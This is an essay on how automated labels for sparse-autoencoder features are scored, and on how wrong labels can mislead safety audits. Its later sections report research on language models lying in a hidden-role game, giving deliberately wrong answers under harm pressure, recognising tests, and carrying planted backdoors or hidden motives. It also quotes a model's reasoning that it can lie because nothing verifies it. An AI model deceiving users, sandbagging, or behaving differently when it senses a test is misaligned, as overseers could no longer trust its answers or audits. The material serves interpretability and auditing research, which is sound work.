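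Paulo and colleagues introduced two scores that are cheaper than simulation, called detection and fuzzing. In detection, the scorer sees whole passages and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in each one. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. Researchers often report either score as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct items the scorer accepts and the share of incorrect items it rejects, so guessing gives 0.5. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B costs about $600 by detection, $700 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation.

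The two tests reveal different faults in a label. For example, a feature might fire on "return" only in texts about tax, but be labelled "the word 'return'". The label does well on fuzzing because it fits the marked tokens. It does worse on detection if the test includes passages about returning home, because the scorer will wrongly predict that the feature fires on them.

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, also use a score called purity. The scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the label, from 0 to 2, and the researchers drop the unclear cases rated 1. They then sort the rest by how strongly the feature fires and check whether the passages that express the label come first. If the order is mice, mice, tax law, mice, the share of passages so far that are about mice is 1, 1 and ¾ at the three mouse passages, so the purity of "mice" is the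 average, about 0.92. A label as broad as "text" would have perfect purity, since every passage expresses it, but it would fail detection.

People's judgements partly agree with these scores. When Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate 81 labels against passages, the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. But the ratings and the three scores all measure only how well a label fits the text. They don't depend on what the model does with the feature, which is why features from networks with random weights can score well.

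Researchers knew before SAE labels became common that explaining when a neuron fires may not explain how the model uses it. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Huang and colleagues that a neuron's explanation can have a high simulation score and still miss the neuron's causal role. Paulo and colleagues therefore added an intervention score. They turned a feature up while the model wrote, then measured how much the resulting text raised the probability that the scorer assigned to the label. For features of Gemma 2 9B, this score had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing. One feature made the model write words about reputation, although its detection score was only 0.6. A researcher who kept only labels with high fuzzing or detection scores could discard features whose effects are easy to describe.

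### Labels that are half right

A score also depends on which passages are in the test. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of text will probably mention neither. In that case, a scorer given the label "Socrates" will correctly predict that the feature doesn't fire on any passage, and the label will get a perfect score even though it omits Los Angeles.

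Tests with equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages avoid this extreme case. If half of the activating passages are about Los Angeles, the label "Socrates" gets a balanced accuracy of about 0.75. A researcher who saw that score might check the missed passages, but could easily overlook it in an average over thousands of features. If the researcher tests only the strongest activations and these are all about Socrates, the score is perfect again.

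In Zhang and Wang's own test, the scorer gets three passages, with low, medium and high activation, and orders them by activation using only the label. Guessing would succeed one time in six. They applied the test to features from more than 600 SAEs and focused on dominant features, those that supply the largest share of the total activation. The scorer's orderings were correct 61.8% of the time on average for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest.

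Zhang and Wang call dominant features "systematically less interpretable", which is a strong description of a gap of 2.3 percentage points. The gap is statistically clear on average, but about a third of the SAEs did not show it, and it was not significant for two of the seven designs. It is a reason to report scores for dominant features separately, though not to distrust a particular dominant feature. A simple average gives equal weight to features that rarely contribute and features that contribute constantly.

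### A rule that ignores the label

Chen asked how well someone could do on published tests without the label. Chen analysed 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, covering 500 randomly chosen features. Each feature has twenty activating passages and five others. The pipeline cut the activating passages to 17 tokens around the point where the feature fires most strongly, so the peak falls on the centre token in 91.3% of them. As a result, the centre token is almost always marked in activating passages and almost never in the others. Answering "yes" whenever the centre token is marked gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that scored these runs with the labels, mainly Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B.

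The figure of 0.979 depends on marks that Chen rebuilt from the pipeline's code, because Neuronpedia did not store the originals. In activating passages, the code marks every token on which the feature fires at 30% or more of its peak, so Chen could recover the marks from the stored activations. In the other passages, it marks tokens at random positions but restarts the random number generator from the same seed each time, so the marks fall in the same places. Chen inferred which version of the code Neuronpedia had used. If the positions were truly random, the centre rule would score 0.880, and its advantage over the language models would no longer be statistically clear (p = 0.16).

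The code also marks more tokens in non-activating passages than in activating ones, 3.6 on average against 1.9. This cue doesn't depend on the seed, and a rule that only counts the marks scores 0.969.

The language models may not have used either cue. Chen found 16 items per scorer in which the centre mark pointed to the wrong answer, and the scorers usually gave the right one. But they tended to be more accurate on features where counting the marks worked well, so Chen leaves open whether they used the count. Either way, a score of 0.838 is little evidence about the labels, because a rule that ignores the labels can do better on the same items.

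Delphi, a library from the research group EleutherAI that grew out of Paulo and colleagues' work, has similar problems. It no longer centres its passages by default, but it always marks the same position in a non-activating passage, and a rule based on that position scores 0.978. Delphi also uses the same random seed to pick passages for labelling and testing, so the labeller had already seen 10 of each feature's 50 activating test passages.

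In a separate test, Chen used simulation to check whether labels help when the position of the peak activation is unpredictable. For 49 features, Chen cut 64-token windows from web text so that the peak fell at a random position. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Its average correlation was 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled among the features. Always predicting the same position scored 0.015 at best. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the correct labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

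Real labels therefore carry information about when features fire. Jev scored higher on Neuronpedia's centred passages, at 0.478, but that test revealed less about the labels, because predicting that every feature fires on the centre token scored about 0.72. The two sets of passages also differed in length and make-up, so position may not explain all of the drop to 0.331 on the other set. Jev ranked the features similarly on both sets (a rank correlation of 0.73), and Chen does not claim that published rankings are wrong.

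A label can easily beat shuffled labels, which are taken from other features, without being the right one. If the right label for a feature is "animals in studies", "mice" will still predict its firing far better than a label about tax law. Beating shuffled labels shows that a label is related to the feature, but to show that it is the best description, an analyst has to compare it with the closest alternatives.

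### Scoring the same features again

A test without such cues can still give a different score when someone repeats it. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much, for roughly 250 features at a time from SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, another open model. They changed one choice at a time:

- the corpus: the Pile, C4 (general web text), Wikipedia or computer code
- the sample: five random draws of ten passages from the 100 on which a feature fired most strongly
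- the labeller: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the phrasing: the original label or one of three paraphrases

They measured reliability by the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much a feature's score changes between conditions. An ICC near 1 means that features with high scores in one condition also have high scores in the others, and an ICC near 0 means that the differences between features do not persist across conditions. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as poor and values of 0.75 or more as good. The table gives the figure for Pythia first, then for Apertus. Slightly negative estimates are effectively zero.

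| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Sample | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Labeller | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Phrasing | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Which features scored best changed even between samples from the same corpus. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features on one sample overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as two random sets of ten would. This variation did not show up in the averages. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four corpora, which may be why Paulo and colleagues found that the choice of corpus made little difference to their scores.

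Fuzzing agreed best with Paulo and colleagues' human raters, but it was unreliable even when only the wording of the label changed. The size of the test may be part of the reason, since van der Ben and colleagues used about ten activating passages per feature, while Paulo and colleagues used 100 when they compared labelling methods.

For every score and both models, the corpus, sample, labeller and phrasing together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE's design. For simulation on Pythia, the sample alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the SAE's design for less than 7%. The design's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 50%. If two papers report different scores for two SAE designs, and each used one corpus and one sample, the difference may have nothing to do with the designs.

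These figures measure reliability, which van der Ben and colleagues distinguish from validity, or whether a score captures what it should. A low ICC doesn't necessarily mean the labels are bad. Suppose that resampling typically moves a score by 0.1. If features' underlying scores typically differ by 0.2, the ICC is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8. If they differ by only 0.05, the ICC falls to 0.2, although each score is just as precise. If every label in a dictionary were equally good, the ICC would be zero.

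Some of the instability may also reflect real differences between datasets. A feature for programming terms should behave differently on GitHub and on Wikipedia, and a label that fits it on one may not fit it on the other. Chen credits *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021) with an early version of the point that explanations depend on the data researchers search for strong activations. But van der Ben and colleagues also found poor reliability between the Pile and C4, both general web text, so specialised features cannot explain all of the instability.

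Each new sample also led to a new label, so the low figures for samples reflect both changes in the label and noise in the test. The study used one scorer and one layer per model. Under the printed simulation prompt, the scorer gives one number per passage, although the paper describes the score as token by token, so the simulation figures may not apply to the standard version.

Averaging over several samples would improve reliability where the ICC is above zero. If the samples vary independently, averaging k of them raises a reliability of ρ to kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). Detection scores would need 14 samples on Pythia and 40 on Apertus to reach a reliability of 0.75.

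### When agreement is evidence of knowledge

Anthropologists also have to judge informants' answers, usually without an answer key. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, worked out when agreement among informants can replace an answer key. In their model, each informant has a competence D, the probability of knowing the answer to a question, and otherwise picks one of the L possible answers at random.

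Two informants both know the answer with probability D₁D₂, and then they agree. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and the guess matches the other's answer with probability 1/L. Therefore

probability of agreement = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/L

For example, two labellers might answer yes-or-no questions about whether a feature fires on a passage. If both have a competence of 0.8, meaning they know the answer to 80% of the questions and guess the rest, each is right on 90%. They agree on 0.64 + 0.18 = 82%.

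Rearranging the formula gives D₁D₂ = (LM − 1)/(L − 1), where M is the observed share of agreement. One pair of informants gives only the product of their competences, but three informants give three products, which are enough to calculate each competence. If the products are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, the competences must be 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Romney and colleagues then infer the answer key by giving more competent informants more weight.

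They tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The competences inferred from agreement correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the real answers, and the inferred key was right on all questions but one. The method wrongly marked as true the statement that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton, because most students had accepted it. With so many students, the method produced probabilities very close to 0 or 1 for every question, including this one.

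The method assumes that the questions have one answer key for everyone, that informants answer independently of each other, and that each informant is equally competent on all the questions. If these assumptions hold, a single number per informant should explain nearly all of the agreement pattern. Romney and colleagues checked this with data from a town in Guatemala, where 24 people had sorted 27 diseases into contagious and non-contagious. One factor explained 69% of the variation and the next only 8%, so the model fitted. When the townspeople sorted the diseases by whether they needed hot or cold remedies, the two largest factors were almost equal, at 23% and 20%, and some informants had negative scores on the larger one. Romney and colleagues concluded that the townspeople had no shared set of beliefs about hot and cold remedies.

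Consensus about the Guatemalan diseases reveals the native category because the people who agree are the people under study. If nearly everyone in the town calls a disease contagious, that is the local belief, whatever a doctor would say. Labellers, however, are observers of another model. Strong agreement among them is good evidence of how language models describe passages, which is closer to the classification shared by Salovesh's phoneticians than to the phonemes of a language. Their agreement is evidence about the studied model only if their errors are independent.

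### Labellers that share their mistakes

When competence is estimated from agreement, shared mistakes make labellers look more competent than they are. Suppose two equally good labellers agree on 82 of 100 yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, each is right on about 90, which is a competence of 0.8 after the usual correction for guessing. But suppose a shared false belief makes both wrong on 20 questions, and they answer the other 80 independently with a competence of about 0.74. They still agree on about 82 questions, all of the 20 and about 62 of the 80, but each is right on only about 70, which is a competence of 0.39.

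In general, if the labellers share a false belief about a fraction c of the questions and have competence D on the rest, the model infers a competence of

√(c + (1 − c)D²)

This rises as c rises, while the true accuracy falls. Adding labellers with the same false beliefs makes the wrong answers look more certain, as with *Spartacus*. The single-factor check catches only some of these cases. If one family of models shares errors that the others don't, its members will agree with each other unusually often and a further factor may appear. If all the labellers share the errors and are about equally competent, every pair agrees too often by the same amount, and one factor still fits.

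Language models are probably not independent labellers, because they learn from much of the same text. Some have also trained on labels that other models wrote. Feldhus and Kopf ask whether labellers favour simple concepts, such as city names, and overlook relations, such as subject-verb agreement. If several labellers share that preference, they could agree on a simple label for a feature that tracks a relation.

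Labellers also usually work from the same evidence, which would be a problem even if they had learned from entirely different text. Any capable labeller that saw only the tokens on which the "say 8" feature fired would probably have made the same mistake as Claude. Agreement is more informative when each labeller has different evidence. For example, one could see passages that activate the feature, another the tokens that the feature promotes, and a third minimal pairs.

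Researchers can test for shared errors by marking each labeller's answers right or wrong on questions with known answers, such as a word's first letter. Romney and colleagues' model predicts that the labellers' answers will be correlated but their errors will not. If one labeller's mistakes predict another's, their agreement deserves less weight.

A labeller and a scorer can also share mistakes, in which case a wrong label may receive a good score. Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in their study. Gemini Flash both paraphrased and scored the labels, so the high reliability across phrasings may be too optimistic. They also found that a feature's labels stayed similar in wording and meaning even when its scores changed a lot, so similar labels don't show that a score is stable. Similar labels also don't guarantee that a feature covers what they name. In Karne's Serbian test,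 labels from Claude and Gemini gave nearly the same result, but features still missed sentences in Cyrillic.

### What to report with a score

Van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to state the corpus, how they chose the passages, the number of samples, and the labeller and its version, and to report at least one measure of stability. Chen asks them to report, beside every score, the score of the best rule that ignores the label, and to build tests in which position and marks don't reveal the answer. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the passages where a feature fired most strongly often failed on passages where it fired more weakly, which is a reason to break scores down by firing strength.

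For the label "animals in studies", a report along these lines might read as follows (all figures are invented):

- **Label:** written by a Gemini model from 40 passages across the full range of firing strengths.
- **Test:** detection on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages from the Pile, none of which the labeller had seen. Half of the non-activating passages mention animals or research.
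- **Score:** a balanced accuracy of 0.84, and between 0.81 and 0.87 on five new samples with the label unchanged. The scorer accepted 95% of the passages with the strongest firing and 60% of those with the weakest.
- **Comparisons on the same passages:** 0.74 for "mice", 0.70 for "medical research", 0.51 for shuffled labels and 0.53 for the best rule that ignores the label.
- **Agreement:** a labeller from another company, which saw only the tokens that the feature promotes, wrote "laboratory animals". On features with known answers, the two labellers' errors had a correlation of 0.3.
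- **Use:** removing the feature lowered the probability of "drug" or "vaccine" more than 99 of 100 control edits of the same size.

The comparison with "mice" and "medical research" is the best evidence for the label's wording, but only the result of removing the feature is direct evidence of whether the model uses the distinction.

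## How a wrong label can mislead a safety audit

A safety audit may cover thousands of transcripts and have to finish before a company releases the model, so auditors seldom have time to run dozens of tests on one feature. Labels offer a short cut. An auditor who wants to know whether a model lies to its users might do the following:

1. Search a feature directory for "deception" and similar words.
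2. Record whether those features fire while the model answers, or turn them up and down and see whether the answers change.
3. Conclude that the model is or isn't deceiving anyone, or that these features do or don't control whether it lies.

The procedure works only if the label "deception" means what the auditor means by it and the model has a matching category.

### How each step can go wrong

A search of the feature labels returns the closest ones, even when none is a good match. The dictionary may have no feature for the kind of deception that matters, or it may have one that has no label because it never fired on the labeller's corpus. In either case, the auditor sees a page of results that doesn't show that a feature or label is missing.

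Even when a feature has a label, the label can be too broad or too narrow, or it can name a topic when the auditor needs to identify an act. The examples in the table are invented.

| Error | Example | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No label for the category | No feature separates hiding facts from a supervisor from ordinary tact | The auditor watches the nearest features instead and finds their silence reassuring |
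| Label too broad | "Deception", on a feature that fires only on false claims by politicians | A false expense report passes as honest |
| Label too narrow | "Lying to a supervisor", on a feature that fires on any report to a supervisor | An honest report raises an alarm |
| Label for the topic, not the act | "Deception", on a feature that fires on text about deception | An essay on lying raises an alarm and a lie does not |

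A labeller is especially likely to confuse topic and act in the case of deception, because the topic is easier to recognise in text. Web passages about deceit share words like "betrayed" and "cover-up". A skilful lie reads like a sincere statement, and a labeller usually can't check whether it was true. If a model did have a feature for telling lies, a labeller working from passages might well call it "confident first-person statements", and a search of the labels for "deception" would miss it.

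A failed steering experiment doesn't by itself show that a feature's label is wrong. An auditor can turn down a correctly labelled feature and see no change, because another part of the model makes up for the loss or because later layers hardly use it. The title of an Anthropic research note by Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, states the second point as a finding.

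### A game that rewards lying

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried the auditor's procedure on models they had given a reason to lie. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, which has hidden factions. The five players are three Liberals, a Fascist and the Fascist Leader. The Fascists win if the others elect the Leader president within ten rounds.

Each model received an invented transcript of the first five rounds of a game and part of the sixth. The model played the Fascist Leader and had just won the nomination for president. Two players demanded to know its party, and one added, "Liberal or Fascist? Say Directly." The rules forbade lying in speeches, but nobody enforced them, and the new president could pardon any offence. The model would probably lose the game if it answered honestly, but might win by lying.

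All 38 models lied at least once, but even a model that lies in only a fifth of its games has an 89% chance of lying at least once in ten. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30. Grok 3 had the lowest rate, with two lies in ten trials. Some models planned their lies openly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning included "since the system can't verify, you can lie". In a version with teams called Truthers and Liars, Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted to being a Liar. Politics doesn't seem to matter much, because all six models that played a version about snails and slugs also lied at least once.

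DeLeeuw and colleagues then looked inside Google's Gemma 2, using Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public dictionaries for it. They searched the labels for words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "manipulation". Four of the features they found stayed silent during most of the lies:

- 14971, "deception and betrayal"
- 1741, "falsehoods in political speech"
- 6442, "deception and manipulation"
- 10248, "misinformation in news contexts"

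Only feature 5665 fired reliably. The paper labels it "secrecy in interactions" in one place and "secrecy in relationships" in another. The difference is small, but it would matter when deciding whether the label covers a political game.

The researchers steered Llama 3.3 70B using a Goodfire dashboard, on which −1 suppresses a feature as far as possible and +1 raises it to its maximum. They picked over 100 features by hand, many with labels about deception, lying or scheming, and tried them on the snails-and-slugs game. Llama, playing the leader of the Slugs, kept claiming to be a Snail whether the feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to −1 or +1. By contrast, turning down a feature labelled "Bananas and banana-related concepts" did stop Llama from mentioning bananas.

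According to the main text, no deception feature stopped the lying when turned down, but an appendix lists some odd cases. Turning down three features at once occasionally prevented a lie, but it also badly garbled the text. Turning up "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly. It was the only feature that did so, and its label describes the victims of deception. An auditor looking for a feature that makes a model lie would probably have started with one whose label described liars.

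### Why the labelled features stayed silent

DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the labels may be inaccurate, or that the lying may come from computations spread too widely for any single feature to capture. Their experiment is also consistent with several other explanations.

The features may track text about deception, which would explain the banana result. Suppressing a topic feature keeps the topic out of the text, but a model can lie without mentioning deception. A fair comparison would test whether suppressing "tactical deception" stops Llama from writing about deception, as suppressing "bananas" stops it from writing about bananas. If it does, the label is right about the topic, and the auditor was wrong to expect the feature to control whether the model deceives.

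The game's instructions could be used as a further test. They include sentences such as "Deception in official speeches is a violation of the Constitution", so a feature for the topic of deception should fire there, before the model has written anything. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report the features' activity on the instructions separately from their activity on the speech. If the four features fired on the instructions but not during the speech, the topic explanation would be very likely. If they were inactive on both, their labels would be poor even as names for a topic.

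Gemma may also not have been lying. The smallest models in the study often confused their role, and Gemma 2 is fairly small. If a model writes "I am a Liberal" because it has lost track of which side it is on, it has made a mistake, and a deception feature should not fire. Asking Gemma privately for its role at the same point in the game would settle whether it was confused. The features also did not fire on some texts from an earlier experiment, in which GPT-4 played a stockbroker who hid insider trading from its managers. The doubt is stronger there because Gemma only read those texts, and a feature for telling lies has no reason to fire when a model reads someone else's lies.

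Even a model that keeps track of its role might treat a false speech in a game differently from a lie to a user. In Pike's parliament, the same words counted as different acts depending on whether they advanced or delayed a bill. The prompt tells the model to "PLAY THIS GAME RUTHLESSLY TO WIN", and the researchers acknowledge that they therefore can't make claims about lies that arise unprompted. Gemma or Llama may treat "I am a Liberal" like a bluff at cards. Comparing the same false statement inside and outside a game would show whether the model responds to the difference.

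The steering results are also weaker evidence than the number of features suggests. DeLeeuw and colleagues had no budget for computing and don't report how many times they tried each feature. If an edit cut the rate of lying from 100% to 50%, a single trial would still produce a lie half the time, and the edit would appear to have failed. Five trials would all produce lies only about 3% of the time. They also recorded which features fired in Gemma but steered Llama, so we don't know whether the suppressed features were active during Llama's lies. And they point out that in the garbled cases, the edits may have disrupted lying along with much else the model needs to play.

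These objections concern why the features didn't fire, but an auditor who searched Gemma's labels for deception and relied on the best matches would still have missed most of these false statements. Feature 5665 would not have helped much either. Everyone in the game has a secret role, so it may fire just as reliably when an honest Liberal speaks. The study has no honest games for comparison.

In the same paper, DeLeeuw and colleagues wrote 149 prompts about insider trading and sorted a Llama model's responses by whether it made the trade, found one without making it, or refused. They compared average feature activity between the trades and the refusals, and the two groups separated visibly when plotted. But the features that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions", "Trade execution code patterns" and "Quantity fields in structured data". A difference in subject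 matter would produce the same pattern, and making an illegal trade isn't the same as lying about it. The researchers also chose the features using the same prompts they used to show the separation, so the result is a reason to test these features on new cases.

### Reports of experience

A wrong label can also mislead when steering works. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) studied when language models claim to have experiences, and drew a conclusion from features labelled for deception and role-play. They found that such claims became far more common after a prompt telling a model to "focus on any focus itself" and keep feeding its output back into its input. GPT-4.1, for example, made them in all 50 trials after this prompt and in none after three control prompts.

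To test whether the claims were a performance, the researchers used Goodfire's tools to steer Llama 3.3 70B. After the same prompt, they asked whether the model was subjectively conscious in that moment and told it to answer as honestly as possible. In each trial they picked two to four features from a set with labels such as "Acts of deception and dishonesty" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona", and turned them all down or all up. Llama claimed to be conscious in 96% of 50 trials with the features turned down, and in 16% with them turned up.

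Berg and colleagues argue that if the models' claims of experience were role-play, amplifying role-play should have produced more of them. It produced fewer, so they suggest that models "may be roleplaying their denials of experience rather than their affirmations". They don't claim that any model is conscious, but they warn that training models to deny experience could teach them that describing their own states truthfully is an error, which would make them harder to monitor.

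They ran several checks. Under the control prompts, steering produced no claims of experience in either direction, so suppression doesn't make Llama say yes to everything. They considered whether it merely loosened the model's safety training, which teaches models to deny being conscious. If so, it should also have produced more violent, sexual or otherwise disallowed text, and it didn't. (Amplification did raise the average toxicity rating from 1.00 to 2.05 on a five-point scale, in 20 trials.)

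Their most important check used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. Llama answered 44% of the questions truthfully with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified, and suppression gave more truthful answers in 28 of 29 categories. Berg and colleagues infer that the features may lie on a general axis of honesty. The questions have known answers and mostly have nothing to do with consciousness, so this test is much better evidence than the labels.

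The result still doesn't establish honesty. The comparison is between two edited versions of Llama, so it can't show that suppression made the model more truthful than usual; amplification may have made it less truthful. The judge model could label an answer only "truthful" or "deceptive", so muddled answers and honest mistakes had to get one of those labels. A model can also repeat a misconception without being deceptive. It may lack the correct information, or the edit may have made it write in the voice of someone who does. Berg and colleagues also don't report the effect of editing unrelated features equally strongly, which matters because strong edits of many kinds can damage accuracy.

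The topic explanation accounts for the consciousness results without appealing to honesty. If the features represent the theme of pretence, amplifying them should bring that theme into the answer. Several of the amplified answers fit this explanation. One describes the model as "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness", and another includes the sentence "My words are a fabrication of awareness". A model writing about pretence will naturally describe its own awareness as a pretence, which the experiment counts as a denial. It would describe its friendliness or opinions in much the same way. The topic explanation accounts less well for the TruthfulQA results, because a theme of pretence would not obviously make answers about economics worse.

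Berg and colleagues plot the effects of six features individually, including "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". DeLeeuw and colleagues steered the feature with that label to both extremes, and Llama still lied. Both studies used the same model and an SAE from the same supplier. If this feature controlled whether Llama says what it takes to be true, turning it down should have had some effect on a plain lie about being a Snail. The comparison is inexact because Berg and colleagues stayed between −0.6 and +0.6, where they considered steering most stable, while DeLeeuw and colleagues went to −1 and +1 with few trials. Still, the two results together cast some doubt on the honesty reading.

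With the six features named only A to F, the experiment shows that pushing them one way makes Llama affirm experience after a certain prompt, and pushing them the other way makes it deny experience and miss more questions on TruthfulQA. That result is interesting, but it doesn't show which answers were role-play. That part of the conclusion depends on the labels "deception" and "roleplaying", which came from Goodfire's labelling process.

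Berg and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might describe experience in the first person by imitating human writing, without representing this as role-play, in which case role-play features would have no bearing on it. And they can't rule out some interference with the training that taught the model to deny being conscious.

A test with known answers could separate the explanations. After the same inward-looking prompt, researchers could ask Llama whether the conversation contains a photograph, or whether its first reply was in French. If suppressing the features made its answers more accurate and amplifying them made its answers less accurate, while changing unrelated features had neither effect, the evidence that the features affect honesty would be much stronger. If amplifying them only made Llama describe everything as an illusion, the label would describe a theme in Llama's output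 rather than its honesty.

### What silence is worth

The more real cases a feature catches, the more it should reassure an auditor when it doesn't fire. Suppose the auditor expects 100 of 1,000 transcripts to contain deception (a prior of 10%), and the feature fires by mistake on 1% of the honest ones.

Suppose the feature fires on 5 of the 100 deceptive transcripts and 9 of the 900 honest ones. It does not fire on the other 986, of which 95, or 9.6%, are deceptive. The auditor began with a 10% chance of deception, so they learn almost nothing when the feature does not fire. If the feature instead fired on 90 of the deceptive transcripts, only 10 of the 901 transcripts where it did not fire would be deceptive, or 1.1%.

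In general, with a prior p, a catch rate s and a false-alarm rate f,

P(deceptive | silent) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

| Catch rate | Chance of deception if the feature is silent | Chance of deception if it fires |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.6% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 85% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 91% |

A detector that misses most deception is much more useful when it fires than when it doesn't. Even a feature that misses 95 of 100 deceptive cases raises the chance of deception from 10% to 36% when it fires, provided that it fires on only about 1 in 100 honest cases. A feature that tracks a topic may also give many false alarms, since it could fire on every honest conversation about fraud.

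Monitoring more features helps only if they miss different cases. Ten features that each independently catch 5% of cases would together catch about 40%. Their combined false-alarm rate would be nearly 10%, and if none of them fired, the chance of deception would still be 6.9%. But if all ten were labelled from passages about betrayal and scandal, they may well all miss the same undramatic lies, in which case checking the other nine after the first failed to fire would add no information.

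Catch rates can vary enormously from one kind of lie to another. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on labelled examples of honest and deceptive answers and then tried them on lies of other kinds. The model was Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. At a layer about two-thirds of the way through it, a standard linear probe (logistic regression) caught these shares:

- 99% of lies in which the model tried to convince a user of something false about itself, such as being human
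- 76% of deliberately wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in a harmful context
- 10% of denials by a model that knew the user's gender and had been trained to keep it secret
- almost none of the cases in which the model denied knowing how to do something hazardous

On the hazardous questions, the probe gave a lie a higher deception score than an honest answer only 13% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The information needed to tell them apart was probably available inside the model. Moustafa and colleagues asked the model whether its last response had been deceptive, then trained a new probe on the resulting activations, using examples from the same dataset. The new probe scored the lie higher 95% of the time.

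These probes had an advantage over the features an auditor finds by searching, because they were trained on actual examples of deception. In a separate comparison on Gemma 2, using SAE features instead of whole activations made little difference. If trained detectors can drop from 99% to nothing when the kind of lie changes, an auditor can't assume any particular catch rate for a feature chosen only by its label. Features can also miss content in one script that they catch in another.

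### Audits in which internal units helped

Features have also led researchers to correct explanations, and in the better cases they used the label only as a starting point. In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, an Anthropic research note, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to questions it can otherwise answer when they appear in a harmful context. Its accuracy in that context was 48.1%, and turning down a single feature for refusal raised it to 93%.

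This evidence would be nearly as good if the feature had a number instead of a label, because the outcome was the share of correct answers on questions with an answer key. Moustafa and colleagues used a benchmark that counts such wrong answers as lies when they contradict knowledge the model has demonstrated. An auditor who accepted that description would have searched for "deception" and missed the refusal feature. To establish that "refusal" is the best name for what the feature does, one would still want to test the closest alternatives, such as "danger" or "reluctance", and make the same edit to other features that fire on these questions.

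Auditors have also used model internals to study whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind begins his December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with Anthropic's work on this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, as one of the examples that most influenced him. If a model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, its good behaviour in the test is weak evidence about how it will behave elsewhere. An auditor can suppress the features that seem to track recognition and run the test again.

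A label such as "evaluation" can be wrong in any of the ways listed in the table above. The feature might track exam questions, the tidy layout of benchmarks, or stories about people under scrutiny. Worse behaviour after the edit doesn't prove that the label was right, since a strong edit in almost any direction may make a model behave worse. The auditor needs to compare the edit with equally large edits to unrelated features, and to check that, without any edit, the feature is more active on tests than on real conversations that look just like them.

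Neurons can serve the same purpose as features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search pick neurons for safety tasks, using the passages on which each neuron fires most strongly, its automated description and the words it promotes. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Relying on descriptions is therefore a reasonable substitute for training a classifier only when an auditor has no examples of the behaviour.

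To find hidden behaviours, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. They tested models that researchers had deliberately given a flaw. Some misbehaved only when a secret trigger appeared, some had become broadly malicious after training on a narrow bad habit, and some had picked up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. Starting from what training changed avoids the first error in the auditor's procedure, because nobody has to guess the right search word. The auditor then uses the descriptions to interpret a short list of neurons, and the researchers can check the auditor's answer because they know what flaw they planted.

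They also examined models that had undergone "unlearning", which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so an auditor who relied only on the models' answers would have passed those models.

SAE features had more mixed results when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them on the altered Claude Haiku 3.5, revealing the model's odd habits but not its hidden motive. A labeller could name each habit in plain English. The motive that linked them may have had no feature, or no label that anyone would have thought to look up.

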